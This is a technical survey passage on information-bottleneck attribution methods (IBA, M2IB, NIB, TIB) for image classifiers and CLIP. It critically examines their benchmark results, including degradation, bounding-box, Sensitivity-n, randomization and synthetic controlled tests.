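cos(e_text, g(Z)) − β · L_I

where e_text is the embedding of the caption, Z is the noisy layer, g is the rest of the image encoder and L_I is the information loss. To score the words, M2IB adds noise to the text encoder and uses the image's embedding as the target. The same photograph gets a different map if the caption changes.

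Cosine similarity can replace the cross-entropy because of the bound that Alemi and colleagues used. Wang and colleagues model the caption's embedding as a Gaussian centred on the noisy image's embedding, so its log probability is a constant minus half the squared distance between the two embeddings. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos, so raising the similarity raises the lower bound on the information that Z contains about the caption.

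M2IB fits the image and text masks independently, each against the full embedding of the other input, so the highlighted words don't necessarily describe the highlighted regions. For example, if a photograph shows a dog and a cat and the caption mentions both, the image mask could keep mostly the dog while the text mask keeps mostly "cat".

M2IB keeps the noise and the optimization for each input. Its scores are still KL divergences, but they are a less reliable measure of information. IBA matches its noise to the measured mean and standard deviation of each activation, whereas M2IB uses noise with a mean of 0 and one standard deviation σ for the whole layer. It then compares the result with a standard Gaussian. Suppose an activation equals 10 for every image and so carries no information about them. At λ = 0.5, IBA would give it 0.46 bits, and M2IB with σ = 1 would give it 18.5. The average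 score is still an upper bound on the information, but it can be very loose, and the map may highlight activations simply because they are large.

The choice of σ also affects what a score of zero means. If σ² is 0.01, an activation that M2IB has replaced entirely with noise still scores 2.6 bits. Wang and colleagues tried values of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and got their best results with 1, where pure noise scores zero.

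The maps are also coarse. The image encoder in the experiments, ViT-B/32, divides a 224-by-224-pixel photograph into 49 patches, so each map starts as a 7-by-7 grid, compared with 28 by 28 for IBA in VGG-16.

Wang and colleagues tested M2IB on 2,000 captioned images from the web (Conceptual Captions) and on 500 chest X-rays with descriptions of the findings (MS-CXR). For the X-rays they used a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology. They ran three main tests:

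- Confidence drop is the average fall in similarity after multiplying the image by its map, or after keeping only the higher-scoring half of the tokens. Lower is better.
- Confidence increase is the percentage of pairs whose similarity rises after the same change.
- ROAR+ replaces the highest-scoring parts with uninformative values, fine-tunes CLIP on the damaged pairs and measures how much worse it performs than after fine-tuning on intact pairs. Higher is better.

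The table shows the result for M2IB, followed by the best result among five other methods.

| Test | Web images | Web captions | X-rays | X-ray descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence drop | 1.11 / 1.12 | 1.06 / 1.06 | 0.55 / 0.81 | 2.28 / 1.16 |
| Confidence increase | 41.6 / 37.4 | 38.6 / 46.9 | 45.9 / 35.1 | 35.5 / 57.2 |
| ROAR+ | 10.6 / 7.7 | 60.4 / 53.6 | 38.7 / 25.5 | 16.3 / 15.8 |

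M2IB does well on images, but on text it often does worse than methods that try many different masks. Wang and colleagues explain that a short text has few possible masks, so these methods can find a good one by trial and error. But they are slow. RISE, for example, took 7.8 seconds per image-text pair, compared with 1.2 seconds for M2IB.

The ROAR+ results probably favour M2IB somewhat, because Wang and colleagues used the same test, on other pairs, to choose its layer, β and σ. For images, confidence drop is biased towards maps that highlight a large area, since a map equal to 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged and produces no drop.

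M2IB sometimes marks only part of an object, such as a piece of the sea or of a bridge. Wang and colleagues suspect that CLIP relies on only a few patterns in these images. Alternatively, CLIP may use the whole object while M2IB keeps only as much of it as necessary. A smaller β enlarges the marked area, and Wang and colleagues warn that the maps are sensitive to settings like β.

### Removing the noise and β

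*Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* proposes a method called NIB to remove this sensitivity to β, along with the variation between runs that random noise causes. NIB multiplies all the activations z of a layer by a single number λ and lowers it from 1 to 0. The score of position i adds up how much its activations contribute to the similarity S along the way:

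score of i = Σ over channels c of z_ic · ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂z_ic (at λz) dλ

If the similarity is 0.30 with the full layer and 0.05 with every activation set to zero, NIB's scores for all positions add up to 0.25. A dog might score 0.30 and a cat −0.05. The negative score is evidence against a match, which IBA can't show. NIB uses the same formula as Integrated Gradients, with a hidden layer in place of the input and zeros as the starting point.

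The information-theoretic argument for NIB starts with fixed noise, where a smaller λ lowers the upper bound on the information that passes. It then lets the noise shrink to zero so that the result is no longer random. But without noise, multiplying an activation by 0.1 removes no information, because multiplying by 10 restores it. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy*, a survey of information theory in multimodal learning, note that mutual information can be infinite for networks that produce continuous outputs without noise. NIB's scores are therefore shares of a cosine similarity rather than bits. NIB also drops IBA's noise and its optimization for each input, and keeps mainly the idea of scoring positions in a hidden layer.

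NIB's reported gains are 9% for images, 58.83% for text and 63.95% for speed. The abstract says these are over state-of-the-art methods, but all three figures match the improvement over a single method, M2IB, averaged over three datasets. The speed figure is a reduction in time per image-text pair, so NIB is about 2.8 times as fast as M2IB.

M2IB used β = 0.1 for this comparison. Among the other values reported in an appendix, it does considerably better at 0.01. The table shows the confidence drop, where lower is better.

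| Dataset | M2IB, β = 0.1 | M2IB, β = 0.01 | NIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions, images | 1.12 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet, images | 1.16 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Flickr8k, images | 1.47 | 1.25 | 1.45 |
| Conceptual Captions, text | 1.71 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| ImageNet, text | 2.60 | 1.19 | 0.42 |
| Flickr8k, text | 2.08 | 1.18 | 0.46 |

When M2IB uses β = 0.01, the average gain of 9% over it on images, which also counts confidence increase, becomes a loss of about 3%. The gain on text shrinks from 59% to about 40%. M2IB may do better at 0.01 partly because it marks larger areas when β is small. Even so, the advantage over M2IB on images depends on a poor choice of β for M2IB.

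NIB has no β, but its results still depend on the layer. On ImageNet, its confidence drop for text worsens from 0.42 at layer 9 to 3.50 at layer 5, while its results for images improve in earlier layers. More steps should bring the sum closer to the exact integral, yet on Flickr8k the confidence drop for text is best with only 5 steps, at 0.38, and rises to 0.83 with 20.

*TIB*, a paper from a different group that introduces a competing method, compares M2IB and NIB and doesn't reproduce NIB's large advantage on text. With β = 0.1 for M2IB, the confidence drop for text on Conceptual Captions was 0.90 for M2IB and 1.13 for NIB. The NIB paper reported the opposite order, with 1.71 for M2IB and 0.27 for NIB. The values aren't directly comparable because the two papers may have selected the words to keep differently.

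### Captions that do not match the image

M2IB and NIB use the caption as the standard for explaining the image, which makes little sense if the caption is wrong. *TIB* cites research on a large collection of videos in which more than half of the clips did not match their captions. If a photograph of a beach has a caption about a train, some patches will still raise the similarity more than others by chance. M2IB keeps those patches, and the resulting map can look as convincing as one for a correct caption.

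The paper expresses the problem as a decomposition of the information that the noisy layer Z keeps about the paired input Y:

I(Z;Y) = φ · I_aligned + (1 − φ) · I_misaligned + I(Z;Y;S)

Here φ is the share of content that matches, and S is a hidden variable for the kind of match or mismatch. The last term accounts for how Z and Y depend on S. Maximizing the left side rewards accidental connections along with real ones. However, this formula describes an average over many pairs, and M2IB fits a separate mask to each pair. A bad caption can't affect the map for another image, so the objection applies only within a pair.

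The proposed remedy, the Tempered Information Bottleneck (TIB), estimates a variance σ² for each pair, with a high value meaning that the match is unreliable. Leaving out a factor that stabilizes the optimization, the loss is

(d/2) · log σ² + distance² / (2σ²) + β · L_I

where d is the length of the embeddings and the distance is the one between the noisy embedding and its target. A high σ² reduces the reward for matching the caption, so the information penalty has more influence and the map should fade. The logarithm prevents the optimizer from simply raising σ² without limit. For the mask, doubling σ² has the same effect in this loss as doubling β, so TIB resembles M2IB with a different β for each pair.

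The effect may be modest. For a given distance, the best σ² is distance²/d, so if the similarity falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the squared distance rises from 1.4 to 1.8 and σ² rises by only 29%. In practice σ² may differ more, because a small network estimates it from the features of the input being explained, and the stabilizing factor also changes the balance.

TIB keeps the noise and the optimization for each input, but σ also sets the strength of the noise. According to the paper, the noise level can then carry information about the input itself. This makes a score in bits even harder to interpret than in M2IB.

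To test the method, the TIB team made two altered versions of captions from Flickr8k and RefCOCO, a dataset of photographs with descriptions of particular objects. One version leaves out one to three parts of the caption, such as an object or an action. The other replaces one part with something else from the same category. On RefCOCO, they measured the overlap (intersection over union, in percent) between the map and the object's true outline:

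| Method | Original caption | Parts left out | Part replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 8.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| NIB | 12.0 | 9.7 | 7.1 |
| M2IB | 14.2 | 11.8 | 8.7 |
| TIB | 16.3 | 14.2 | 11.8 |

TIB has the highest overlap throughout, but its lead over M2IB grows only from 2.1 points with the original captions to 3.1 points with replaced parts. The standard deviation over five random seeds is about 1 point for TIB and 2 for M2IB.

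The test also doesn't quite measure whether TIB suppresses unjustified explanations, which is its purpose. If the caption replaces "dog" with "cat", TIB should mark little or nothing, yet it scores higher if it marks the dog. High overlap is the right goal only if the altered caption still identifies the object, for example when only its colour is wrong. Some replacements are synonyms, so the altered caption may still be correct.

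A further experiment replaced the estimated variance with a fixed one. Confidence increase fell by 4.2 points for original captions and by 4.1 for captions with a replaced part, so on this measure estimating the variance helps about as much when the caption is unaltered. Confidence drop worsened by 0.12 for original captions and by 0.47 for altered ones, which gives more support to the argument.

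In the TIB team's own tests on samples of real data, TIB had the best result in 12 of 14 comparisons with Grad-CAM, M2IB and NIB. The margins were often small. On images from Conceptual Captions, for example, TIB's confidence drop was 1.00, compared with 1.03 for NIB and 1.11 for M2IB.

The TIB paper reports a puzzling learning rate of 0.01 for 10 steps of Adam, whereas M2IB uses a rate of 1. If TIB adjusts the mask directly and starts from the same value as IBA, λ stays above 0.99 and the map mostly reflects the size of the activations. The paper reports no significant differences between learning rates, which would be surprising if the map depended mainly on the optimization.

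The estimated variance may be useful even without TIB's maps. The team used a language model to make correct captions vaguer, turning "A busy bus station" into a description of a transit hub with travellers. The variance for these captions fell as the optimization ran longer, but it stayed high for captions with a replaced part, so it seems to distinguish a difficult match from a wrong one. When the team removed the 20% of RefCOCO pairs with the highest variance, the overlap rose for all four methods compared, from 8.9 to 10.3 for Grad-CAM and from 16.3 to 18.1 for TIB.

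## How did it perform on the standard tests of attribution methods?

Schulz and colleagues ran four tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 using ImageNet photographs. Three of the tests rank attribution methods, and the fourth checks whether the maps depend on the network's weights. In the ranking tests, IBA beat every competing method in five of the six combinations of test and network. The exception was the degradation test on ResNet-50, where it roughly tied with GuidedGrad-CAM, a combination of Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation.

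### Removing tiles and locating objects

For the degradation test, Schulz and colleagues divide the image into tiles, rank them by total attribution, and replace them one at a time with a constant value. If the attribution map is good, the class probability should fall quickly when they replace the highest-scoring tiles first, and stay high for a long time when they start with the lowest-scoring ones.

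They use both orders because the first alone can mislead. Networks are sensitive to small changes in their input, so covering a tile may disrupt the prediction even if the tile contains nothing meaningful.

To make different networks comparable, they rescale the probability p of the class:

s = (p − b) / (t − b)

Here t is the average probability of the network's top class on intact images, and b is the average output on fully covered ones. If t is 0.8 and b is close to 0, a probability of 0.4 becomes 0.5. A method's score is the area between the curves for the two orders. Random maps score 0 because both orders have the same effect on average. A map scores about 1 if the probability drops to b when the first tiles are covered in one order, but stays near t until almost the last tile in the other.

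The bounding-box test checks whether the high scores lie on the object. ImageNet includes rectangles around the labelled objects. If a box contains n pixels, the test result is the share of the map's n highest-scoring pixels that fall inside it. Schulz and colleagues used 11,849 images whose boxes cover less than 33% of the picture.

The table shows the results of both tests. The tile sizes are in pixels, and higher is better throughout.

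| Method | ResNet-50, tiles 8×8 | ResNet-50, tiles 14×14 | ResNet-50, boxes | VGG-16, tiles 8×8 | VGG-16, tiles 14×14 | VGG-16, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.401 | 0.424 | 0.372 | 0.420 | 0.453 | 0.396 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.491 | 0.515 | 0.388 | 0.460 | 0.493 | 0.373 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | – | – | – | 0.462 | 0.467 | 0.441 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.465 | 0.510 | 0.517 | 0.399 |
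| GuidedGrad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.577 | 0.468 | 0.555 | 0.576 | 0.419 |
| IBA, β = 10/k | 0.572 | 0.571 | 0.620 | 0.582 | 0.585 | 0.593 |
| IBA, β = 100/k | 0.534 | 0.535 | 0.574 | 0.542 | 0.545 | 0.568 |
| Readout Bottleneck, β = 10/k | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.484 | 0.490 | 0.536 | 0.437 |

The Readout Bottleneck does about as well as Grad-CAM in the degradation test. It has a higher box score than any competing method on ResNet-50, but a slightly lower one than layer-wise relevance propagation on VGG-16. Schulz and colleagues couldn't test layer-wise relevance propagation on ResNet-50 because they had no implementation that could handle skip connections.

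### How much the degradation scores show

In the degradation test, IBA leads GuidedGrad-CAM by at most 0.027, and trails it by 0.006 with the larger tiles on ResNet-50. Even such small gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, because Schulz and colleagues used all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. The choice of settings is a bigger concern, because they tuned only IBA to this score, and the values they list allow 3,024 combinations. With β = 100/k, IBA does worse than GuidedGrad-CAM on both networks and at both tile sizes. The test suggests that IBA is about as good as GuidedGrad-CAM, but it is weak evidence that IBA is better.

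Schulz and colleagues point out that removing the least relevant tiles first favours methods that look for sufficient evidence, as IBA does. However, the opposite order can work against IBA. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs that each cover 10% of the image. Either dog is enough for the label, and each remains recognizable until half of it is gone. One map marks a single dog, as IBA's might, and treats everything else as equally unimportant. Another map marks both dogs equally. If covering the background has no effect, the network loses the prediction at these points:

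| Map | Share removed, least relevant first | Share removed, most relevant first | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks one dog | 95% | 55% | 0.40 |
| Marks both dogs | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |

The map of one dog does slightly better in the order that favours sufficient evidence and much worse in the other. The combined score therefore favours the more complete map when an image contains redundant evidence, so IBA's objective alone doesn't explain its good result.

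The value that replaces the tiles matters too. A photograph half covered with constant tiles is unlike anything in the training data, and the network may react to the covering as well as to the missing content. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) demonstrated this problem with VGG-16. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) removed at most 15% of the pixels to limit it. Schulz and colleagues continued until the whole image was covered. They call unfamiliar inputs an inherent problem of masking. They note that retraining the network on the degraded images avoids the problem but takes a lot of computation, and they didn't run that test.

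Changing what replaces the removed pixels can reverse a ranking. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) compares one map from Grad-CAM with one from RISE, which covers an image with many random masks and records the network's output for each. With one of the replacement images, RISE did better than Grad-CAM when the most relevant pixels were removed first and worse when the least relevant were removed first. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found the same problem on a larger scale, ranking methods with nine replacements and 6,000 explanations for a vision transformer. Rankings based on removing the most relevant pixels first depended too much on the replacement to be reliable, both for the transformer and for a newer version of ResNet-50. Schulz and colleagues report results for only one constant value, so a lead of 0.007 or 0.009 might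 disappear with another.

### How much the bounding boxes show

IBA's lead is far larger in the bounding-box test, where it scores 0.152 higher than the best competing method on each network. This lead is hard to attribute to tuning, because Schulz and colleagues didn't choose the settings by this score and IBA also leads at β = 1/k and 100/k.

It is less clear how well the bounding-box test measures faithfulness, because a box shows where people see the object, which may not be what the network used. If a network recognizes locomotives by their tracks, a faithful map scores badly whenever the tracks lie outside the box. Schulz and colleagues don't apply their locomotive example to this test. They mention only that a box around an object that isn't rectangular also contains irrelevant areas.

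The results at β = 100/k show the difference between locating an object and explaining a prediction. On ResNet-50, most of the masks at this setting no longer preserve enough evidence for the label, yet the box score is 0.574, still well above GuidedGrad-CAM's 0.468. The order of the scores may be sensible even where the noise is too strong, but the box test can't confirm that the network relied on the highest-scoring regions.

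Random maps score 0.167, so the boxes cover about a sixth of the image on average. Photographers tend to put the main object near the centre, so a map that always marks the centre would probably score higher without using the network. The paper doesn't include this comparison. Smooth maps may also have an advantage, because a box is one connected area that scattered pixels or thin outlines fill poorly. Smoothness can't fully explain IBA's lead, though, since Grad-CAM's maps are also smooth and score only 0.465 and 0.399.

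Schulz and colleagues also considered measuring the share of an image's total attribution that falls inside the box. They rejected this measure because a few pixels with extreme scores could dominate the sum, which put plain gradients first on ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues later introduced a third measure, Effective Heat Ratios, to quantify how fine-grained a map is.

Bounding boxes can also make localization look better than it is. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight networks. Grad-CAM and its relative Grad-CAM++ scored highest for convolutional networks and most transformers on the pointing game, a conventional box measure that checks only whether the single highest-scoring point lies on the object. Tests against pixel-level outlines showed that the maps didn't locate the objects accurately, and that the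 high scores came largely from the box measure being close to its ceiling. The 2020 test is stricter. With IBA on ResNet-50, 38% of the selected pixels still fall outside the box, so the test is far from its ceiling. But even a perfect score wouldn't show that a map follows an object's outline, because a map that filled the whole box evenly would also get one.

### Masking at random

Sensitivity-n tests whether the attribution scores predict how much the network's output changes when pixels are masked. Schulz and colleagues set n randomly chosen pixels to zero and recorded how far the network's raw score for the class fell. They repeated this with 100 random sets of pixels per image and calculated the correlation between the drop in the class score and the total attribution of the masked pixels. They averaged this correlation over 1,000 images for each n they tested, from a single pixel to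 80% of the image.

When individual pixels were masked, every method's correlation was below about 0.1, and the differences were too small to be useful. Masking tiles of 8 by 8 pixels raised the correlations to about 0.3. Gevaert and colleagues later did something similar by masking whole segments of the image, which gave a clearer signal on large images. Nishankar and colleagues also found that faithfulness correlation, a closely related measure, barely distinguished the methods they tested.

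IBA at β = 10/k had the highest correlation on both networks once the masks covered more than about 2,000 pixels. Schulz and colleagues give this as 2% of all pixels, but it is about 4% of a 224 by 224 image.

Occlusion performed perfectly on Sensitivity-n for very small masks. This is because it scores each tile by how much the output falls when that tile is covered, which is what Sensitivity-n measures for a single tile. The degradation test also assesses how well a map reflects the network, but there Occlusion ranked at the opposite end, scoring only 0.162 on ResNet-50 with tiles of this size, less than a third of IBA's score.

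A correlation of 0.3 is also low in absolute terms, accounting for only about 9% of the variation in the effect of masking. Part of the reason is that Sensitivity-n adds up the scores of the masked pixels, but parts of an image interact. If either of two dogs is enough for the label, masking one has almost no effect but masking both has a large one, and no fixed score for each dog can predict both outcomes. IBA's scores also can't be negative, so they can't predict a rise in the output. IBA still came first with larger masks, even though Schulz and colleagues hadn't tuned it for this test. The Sensitivity-n results are therefore better evidence for IBA than the degradation scores are, although IBA's advantage is limited to masks above a certain size.

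### Randomizing the weights

The fourth test is the layer-by-layer randomization that Zhang and colleagues later repeated for InputIBA. Schulz and colleagues used structural similarity to compare the maps for 200 images before and after randomization. Randomizing the final layer alone reduced the average similarity of the IBA maps by around 0.4. The similarity fell further for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation stayed similar even when a large part of the network was random, and Schulz and colleagues conclude that these two methods don't explain the prediction faithfully.

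The similarity drops by 0.4 but is still around 0.6, even though a random final layer contains no information about the classes. This may be partly because IBA tends to give unusual activations more bits. The layers below the final one are intact, so the activations over the object are as unusual as before, and the object's outline could remain visible whatever the final layer does.

Gevaert and colleagues treat randomization as a pass-or-fail check, because how much a map changes doesn't measure its quality. IBA passes, but so do methods that did much worse in the other tests.

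The check is also a reason to distrust small differences in the degradation test. Guided Backpropagation fails the check, yet it scores higher on degradation than SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients for both networks and both tile sizes. A method can evidently choose good tiles to remove even when its maps hardly depend on the later layers, perhaps because it outlines the main object whatever the network does. GuidedGrad-CAM, IBA's closest competitor in the degradation test, is partly built from Guided Backpropagation.

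### Other datasets and networks

All four tests used the same photographs and two convolutional networks. Gevaert and colleagues compared attribution methods on eight image datasets and found that results on one didn't necessarily hold on another. They also found that measures meant to capture a map's accuracy seem to capture different properties.

IBA's later results vary in the same way. In Khakzar and colleagues' tests on NIH chest X-rays, IBA matched the experts' boxes no better than plain gradients did. IBA had led by a wide margin in the 2020 box test on ResNet-50, scoring 0.620 to plain gradients' 0.259, though the two studies measure agreement differently. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on BERT, IBA's rank also changed from one dataset to another.

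The blood-cell study by Sadafi and colleagues comes closer to repeating the 2020 comparison, because it tests IBA against Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation on a different image network. That network is based on ResNeXt, a later relative of ResNet. When the team removed the marked areas and retrained the classifier, Grad-CAM did best on the smaller dataset, with 106 patients, while IBA and layer-wise relevance propagation did best on the larger one. On the smaller dataset, IBA also marked red blood cells around the white cell the image was meant to show.

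The study isn't fully independent, since two of its authors also worked on InputIBA. Its classifier was also much less accurate than the 2020 classifiers were on their own tasks, at 65% on one dataset and 68% on the other. Average accuracy on the smaller dataset varied by about 7 percentage points between training runs, so small differences between attribution methods on that dataset are hard to interpret.

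Later work gives some support to fitting a mask to each input instead of using the Readout Bottleneck. *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences* compares the two on Xception, another convolutional network. After ten passes over the training data, the readout network's maps were still less consistent and less clear than those from masks fitted to each input. This was a judgement by eye, but it agrees with the scores from 2020.

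Some broader benchmarks since then leave out IBA. One of them, *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024), covers Integrated Gradients, RISE, several versions of Grad-CAM and methods made for vision transformers. Another, by Nishankar and colleagues, tested 13 methods and found that rankings from convolutional networks don't reliably carry over to transformers. For instance, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ located objects poorly in networks with linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation, and in transformers with global attention their maps were unstable under small changes to the input. Like Grad-CAM, IBA assumes that positions in a hidden layer match regions of the image, so its first places on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are weak evidence of how it would rank on a vision transformer.

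## Does it find the right features where these are known?

If researchers know in advance which parts of an input a network uses, they can check an attribution map against them. They can train a network on images designed so that only certain shapes determine the label, but the network may learn to use only some of those shapes.

*AttributionLab* demonstrates this by training a network on two images. One has a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left. The other has a round shape in the centre and another at the lower right. The trained network labels both images correctly. It still does so when only the shapes near the edge remain, but does no better than chance when only the central shapes remain. A map that marks only the edge shapes would be faithful to the network, yet it would score lower in a test that expects both. Larger datasets can have the same problem. A network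 that tells squares from circles perfectly may use the whole square, its straight sides or only its corners.

Researchers can get around this by keeping a trained network and creating inputs to which it responds in a known way, or by setting the network's weights by hand.

### Patches made for a trained network

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, took the first route with a ResNet trained on ImageNet. They started with an image of random noise and optimized a small patch of it until the patch activated a chosen class, keeping the ResNet's weights fixed. A second, untrained network generated the patch, because its structure favours natural-looking patterns. They also moved the patch during optimization so that its effect wouldn't depend on its position.

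Extra terms in the loss control what else a patch does. In the null-feature test, one patch supports class a. A second patch supports class b but should have no effect on the network's raw score for a, written Φ_a. The loss for this null patch is

L_b + [Φ_a(both patches) − Φ_a(patch a alone)]² + [Φ_a(null patch alone) − Φ_a(noise alone)]²

L_b rewards support for class b, and the squared terms penalize any effect the null patch has on the score for class a, whether or not the other patch is present. An attribution map for class a should therefore assign no relevance to the null patch.

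Khakzar and colleagues describe their measure as the null patch's share of the total attribution, but the values make more sense as the attribution to the null patch divided by the attribution to patch a, so that 1 means equal amounts. FullGrad, a method that combines gradients from all layers, scores 1.00. If the measure were a share, all of FullGrad's attribution would be on the null patch, but its maps for two different classes are nearly the same, so it presumably marks both patches. The paper also misprints the formula.

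The other three tests work as follows:

- With two patches for two classes, the maps for the classes should mark different patches. The measure is the overlap of the two maps, which is 0 if the attribution moves completely from one patch to the other and 1 if the maps are identical.
- With a single patch that supports class a and has no effect on class b, only the map for a should mark it. The measure is the correlation, across images, between how strongly the two maps mark the patch relative to its surroundings.
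- In the saturation test, two patches support the same class, and either alone gives the same score as both together. The measure is the correlation, across images, between the attributions to the two patches. It should be high, because they contribute equally.

The table compares IBA with four other methods. One of these, DeepSHAP, approximates Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all combinations of the other features. Lower is better in the first three columns of results, and higher in the last.

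| Method | Null feature | Two patches, two classes | One patch, two classes | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 | 0.176 | 0.050 | 0.243 |
| IBA | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.295 | −0.223 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.507 | 0.934 | 0.221 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.534 | 0.344 | 0.759 | 0.212 |
| Extremal Perturbations | 0.047 | 0.039 | 0.759 | −0.680 |

IBA gives the null patch about a fifth as much attribution as the patch that matters. Its objective probably helps, because IBA tends to replace evidence against the class being explained with noise. The null patch is evidence against class a because it raises the raw score for class b, which lowers the probability of class a when the softmax function turns raw scores into probabilities. The same tendency helps IBA in the test with two patches for two classes.

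That help disappears when the image contains only one patch. IBA's correlation of 0.295 is still the second lowest, but Khakzar and colleagues found that IBA sometimes marked the patch for both classes. They suspect that methods based on removal highlight the only informative part of an image, even if it supports another class. The correlation can't rule this out, because it measures whether the two values rise and fall together, not how large they are. Their conclusion that IBA distinguishes between classes is therefore better supported for images that contain evidence for both.

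In the saturation test, IBA tends to assign more attribution to one of the two patches, as expected for a method that searches for sufficient evidence. Extremal Perturbations looks far more one-sided, but its fixed mask area may explain part of the difference. If the total attribution to two patches is constant, any gain for one is an equal loss for the other, so the correlation is −1 even if the split only varies between 52–48 and 48–52. The positive correlations for Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP are weak evidence that they divide attribution fairly, since both methods also mark patches that contribute nothing.

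Khakzar and colleagues tested IBA at four layers, and the table shows the results for the last. From the first layer to the fourth, the null-feature values are 0.315, 0.311, 0.201 and 0.211. They conclude that IBA behaves properly only in the final layer, but the third does slightly better on the null feature and clearly better with a single patch, at 0.158. If the four layers are ResNet's four groups of blocks, as is usual, Schulz and colleagues applied IBA to ResNet-50 at the end of the second. Anyone who uses their original settings can then expect about 50% more misplaced attribution than the table shows.

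These tests depend on how well the optimization worked. The squared terms make the null patch's effect small but don't guarantee that it is zero, and the paper doesn't report how large the remaining effect is. *AttributionLab* also objects that the generated patches are unlike the images the network was trained on, and that it is unclear which parts of a patch contribute.

### A network that counts colours

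*AttributionLab* avoids both problems by using a hand-programmed convolutional network. Each image has four patches in different colours on a dark grey background, and the network outputs the colour with the most pixels.

The network first has to recognize exact colour values. For a whole number x, the expression

ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the version for i = 127 from the version for i = 126 leaves 1 only when x is exactly 127. Three such detectors, for the red, green and blue values of a pixel, identify one colour. Convolutions then add up the detected pixels, so the raw score for each colour is its number of pixels.

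The correct attribution follows from this design. Each pixel of the most common colour counts as +1, each pixel of the other three colours counts as −1 because it makes the most common colour less probable, and the background counts as 0.

The team scales a map's scores to between −1 and 1 to compare the map with these values. Precision is the share of the map's total attribution that falls on relevant pixels, and recall is the average size of the scores on those pixels. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high.

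The paper plots the precision and recall of each method without listing the values, but it ranks eight methods by F1. For the pixels of the winning colour, which contribute positively, IBA comes second, behind LIME. Extremal Perturbations is fourth, DeepSHAP fifth, Integrated Gradients seventh and Grad-CAM eighth. A revision from February 2024 sets a pass mark of 0.5 for F1, and IBA passes for these pixels. IBA's maps are coarse, so the team compares them with a smoothed version of the correct attribution.

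Smoothing matters because only about half the pixels in each patch have the patch's colour. The rest match the background, in a random pattern. Against the exact pixels, a map that evenly covers the winning patch and nothing else has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67, and a coarse map can't do much better. With smoothing, passing the test shows that IBA finds the right patch, but doesn't show that it finds the right pixels within it.

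IBA does worse when the three losing colours also count as relevant. In a second version of the network, where the team ranked the eight methods by all relevant pixels regardless of sign, IBA came last. Its scores can't be negative and its optimization favours hiding the losing colours, so a reader of the map can't tell a losing colour from the background.

IBA also did badly in another programmed task, where the network counts white pixels and outputs the remainder after dividing by 30. For example, an image with 100 white pixels gives 10. IBA ranked below every other attribution method, beating only a random map and a map with the same value everywhere. The team blames the blur from enlarging the map, and suggests that cross-entropy suits this task less well than choosing between classes. A loss that keeps a predicted number close to its original value, as in one version of Regression IBA,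 might work better.

Passing the colour test doesn't prove that IBA is faithful in general, because the test doesn't include features that interact. Each pixel adds one point to its colour whatever the other pixels are, whereas an image classifier may need both an eye and an ear, or just one of the two. *AttributionLab* uses the environment to filter out methods, on the grounds that a method that fails in a simple case may also be unreliable in complex ones.

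The correct attribution also matches IBA's aim only loosely. Every pixel of the winning colour is equally relevant to the network, but a lead of ten pixels over a single rival already gives a probability of 0.99995. If a colour had a larger lead, IBA could hide many of its pixels and still preserve the prediction, but this would lower IBA's recall.

The people who ran these tests had also worked on variants of IBA. Ashkan Khakzar is an author of both controlled tests and of InputIBA, and Inverse IBA comes from the chest X-ray work of Khakzar and colleagues. Yang Zhang and Yawei Li, who led *AttributionLab*, also worked on InputIBA. The researchers published results unfavourable to IBA, such as its low rank in the white-pixel task. But they reported no result for InputIBA in either test, although its finer maps would suit a task in which single pixels matter.

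A newer type of controlled test plants a known feature during training. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses backdoor attacks, which make a small trigger pattern control a network's prediction. The trigger serves as the correct attribution. Researchers can confirm that the network uses the trigger by adding it and checking that the prediction changes, which they can't do with the shapes in an ordinary synthetic dataset. This check still doesn't show which parts of the trigger the network needs, or what it uses in images without one.

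### When removal tests meet unfamiliar inputs

Researchers can also use a network with known behaviour to check the tests that remove or insert pixels. *AttributionLab* adds channels that switch on for any colour other than the background and the colours to be counted. Random connections carry their output into the counting layers, to imitate a trained network's unpredictable reactions to unfamiliar images.

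The insertion test starts with a blank image and adds pixels in order of attribution score. If the attribution map is good, the class probability should rise early, giving a large area under the curve. The team started from a black image, as is common. To a person, black (0, 0, 0) looks almost the same as the dark grey background (20, 20, 20), but black switches on the extra channels. The class probability can then change because the network responds to black, regardless of what the added pixels contribute.

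DeepSHAP ranked last of the eight methods on the insertion test with these reactions and first without them. IBA ranked seventh both times. But with the reactions, IBA ranked second when judged by the pixels that support the winning colour, so anyone who relied on the insertion test would have rejected one of the better methods for finding those pixels.

The paper also reports how well each test's ranking correlates with the ranking based on the correct attribution:

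| Test | With unseen-input reactions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
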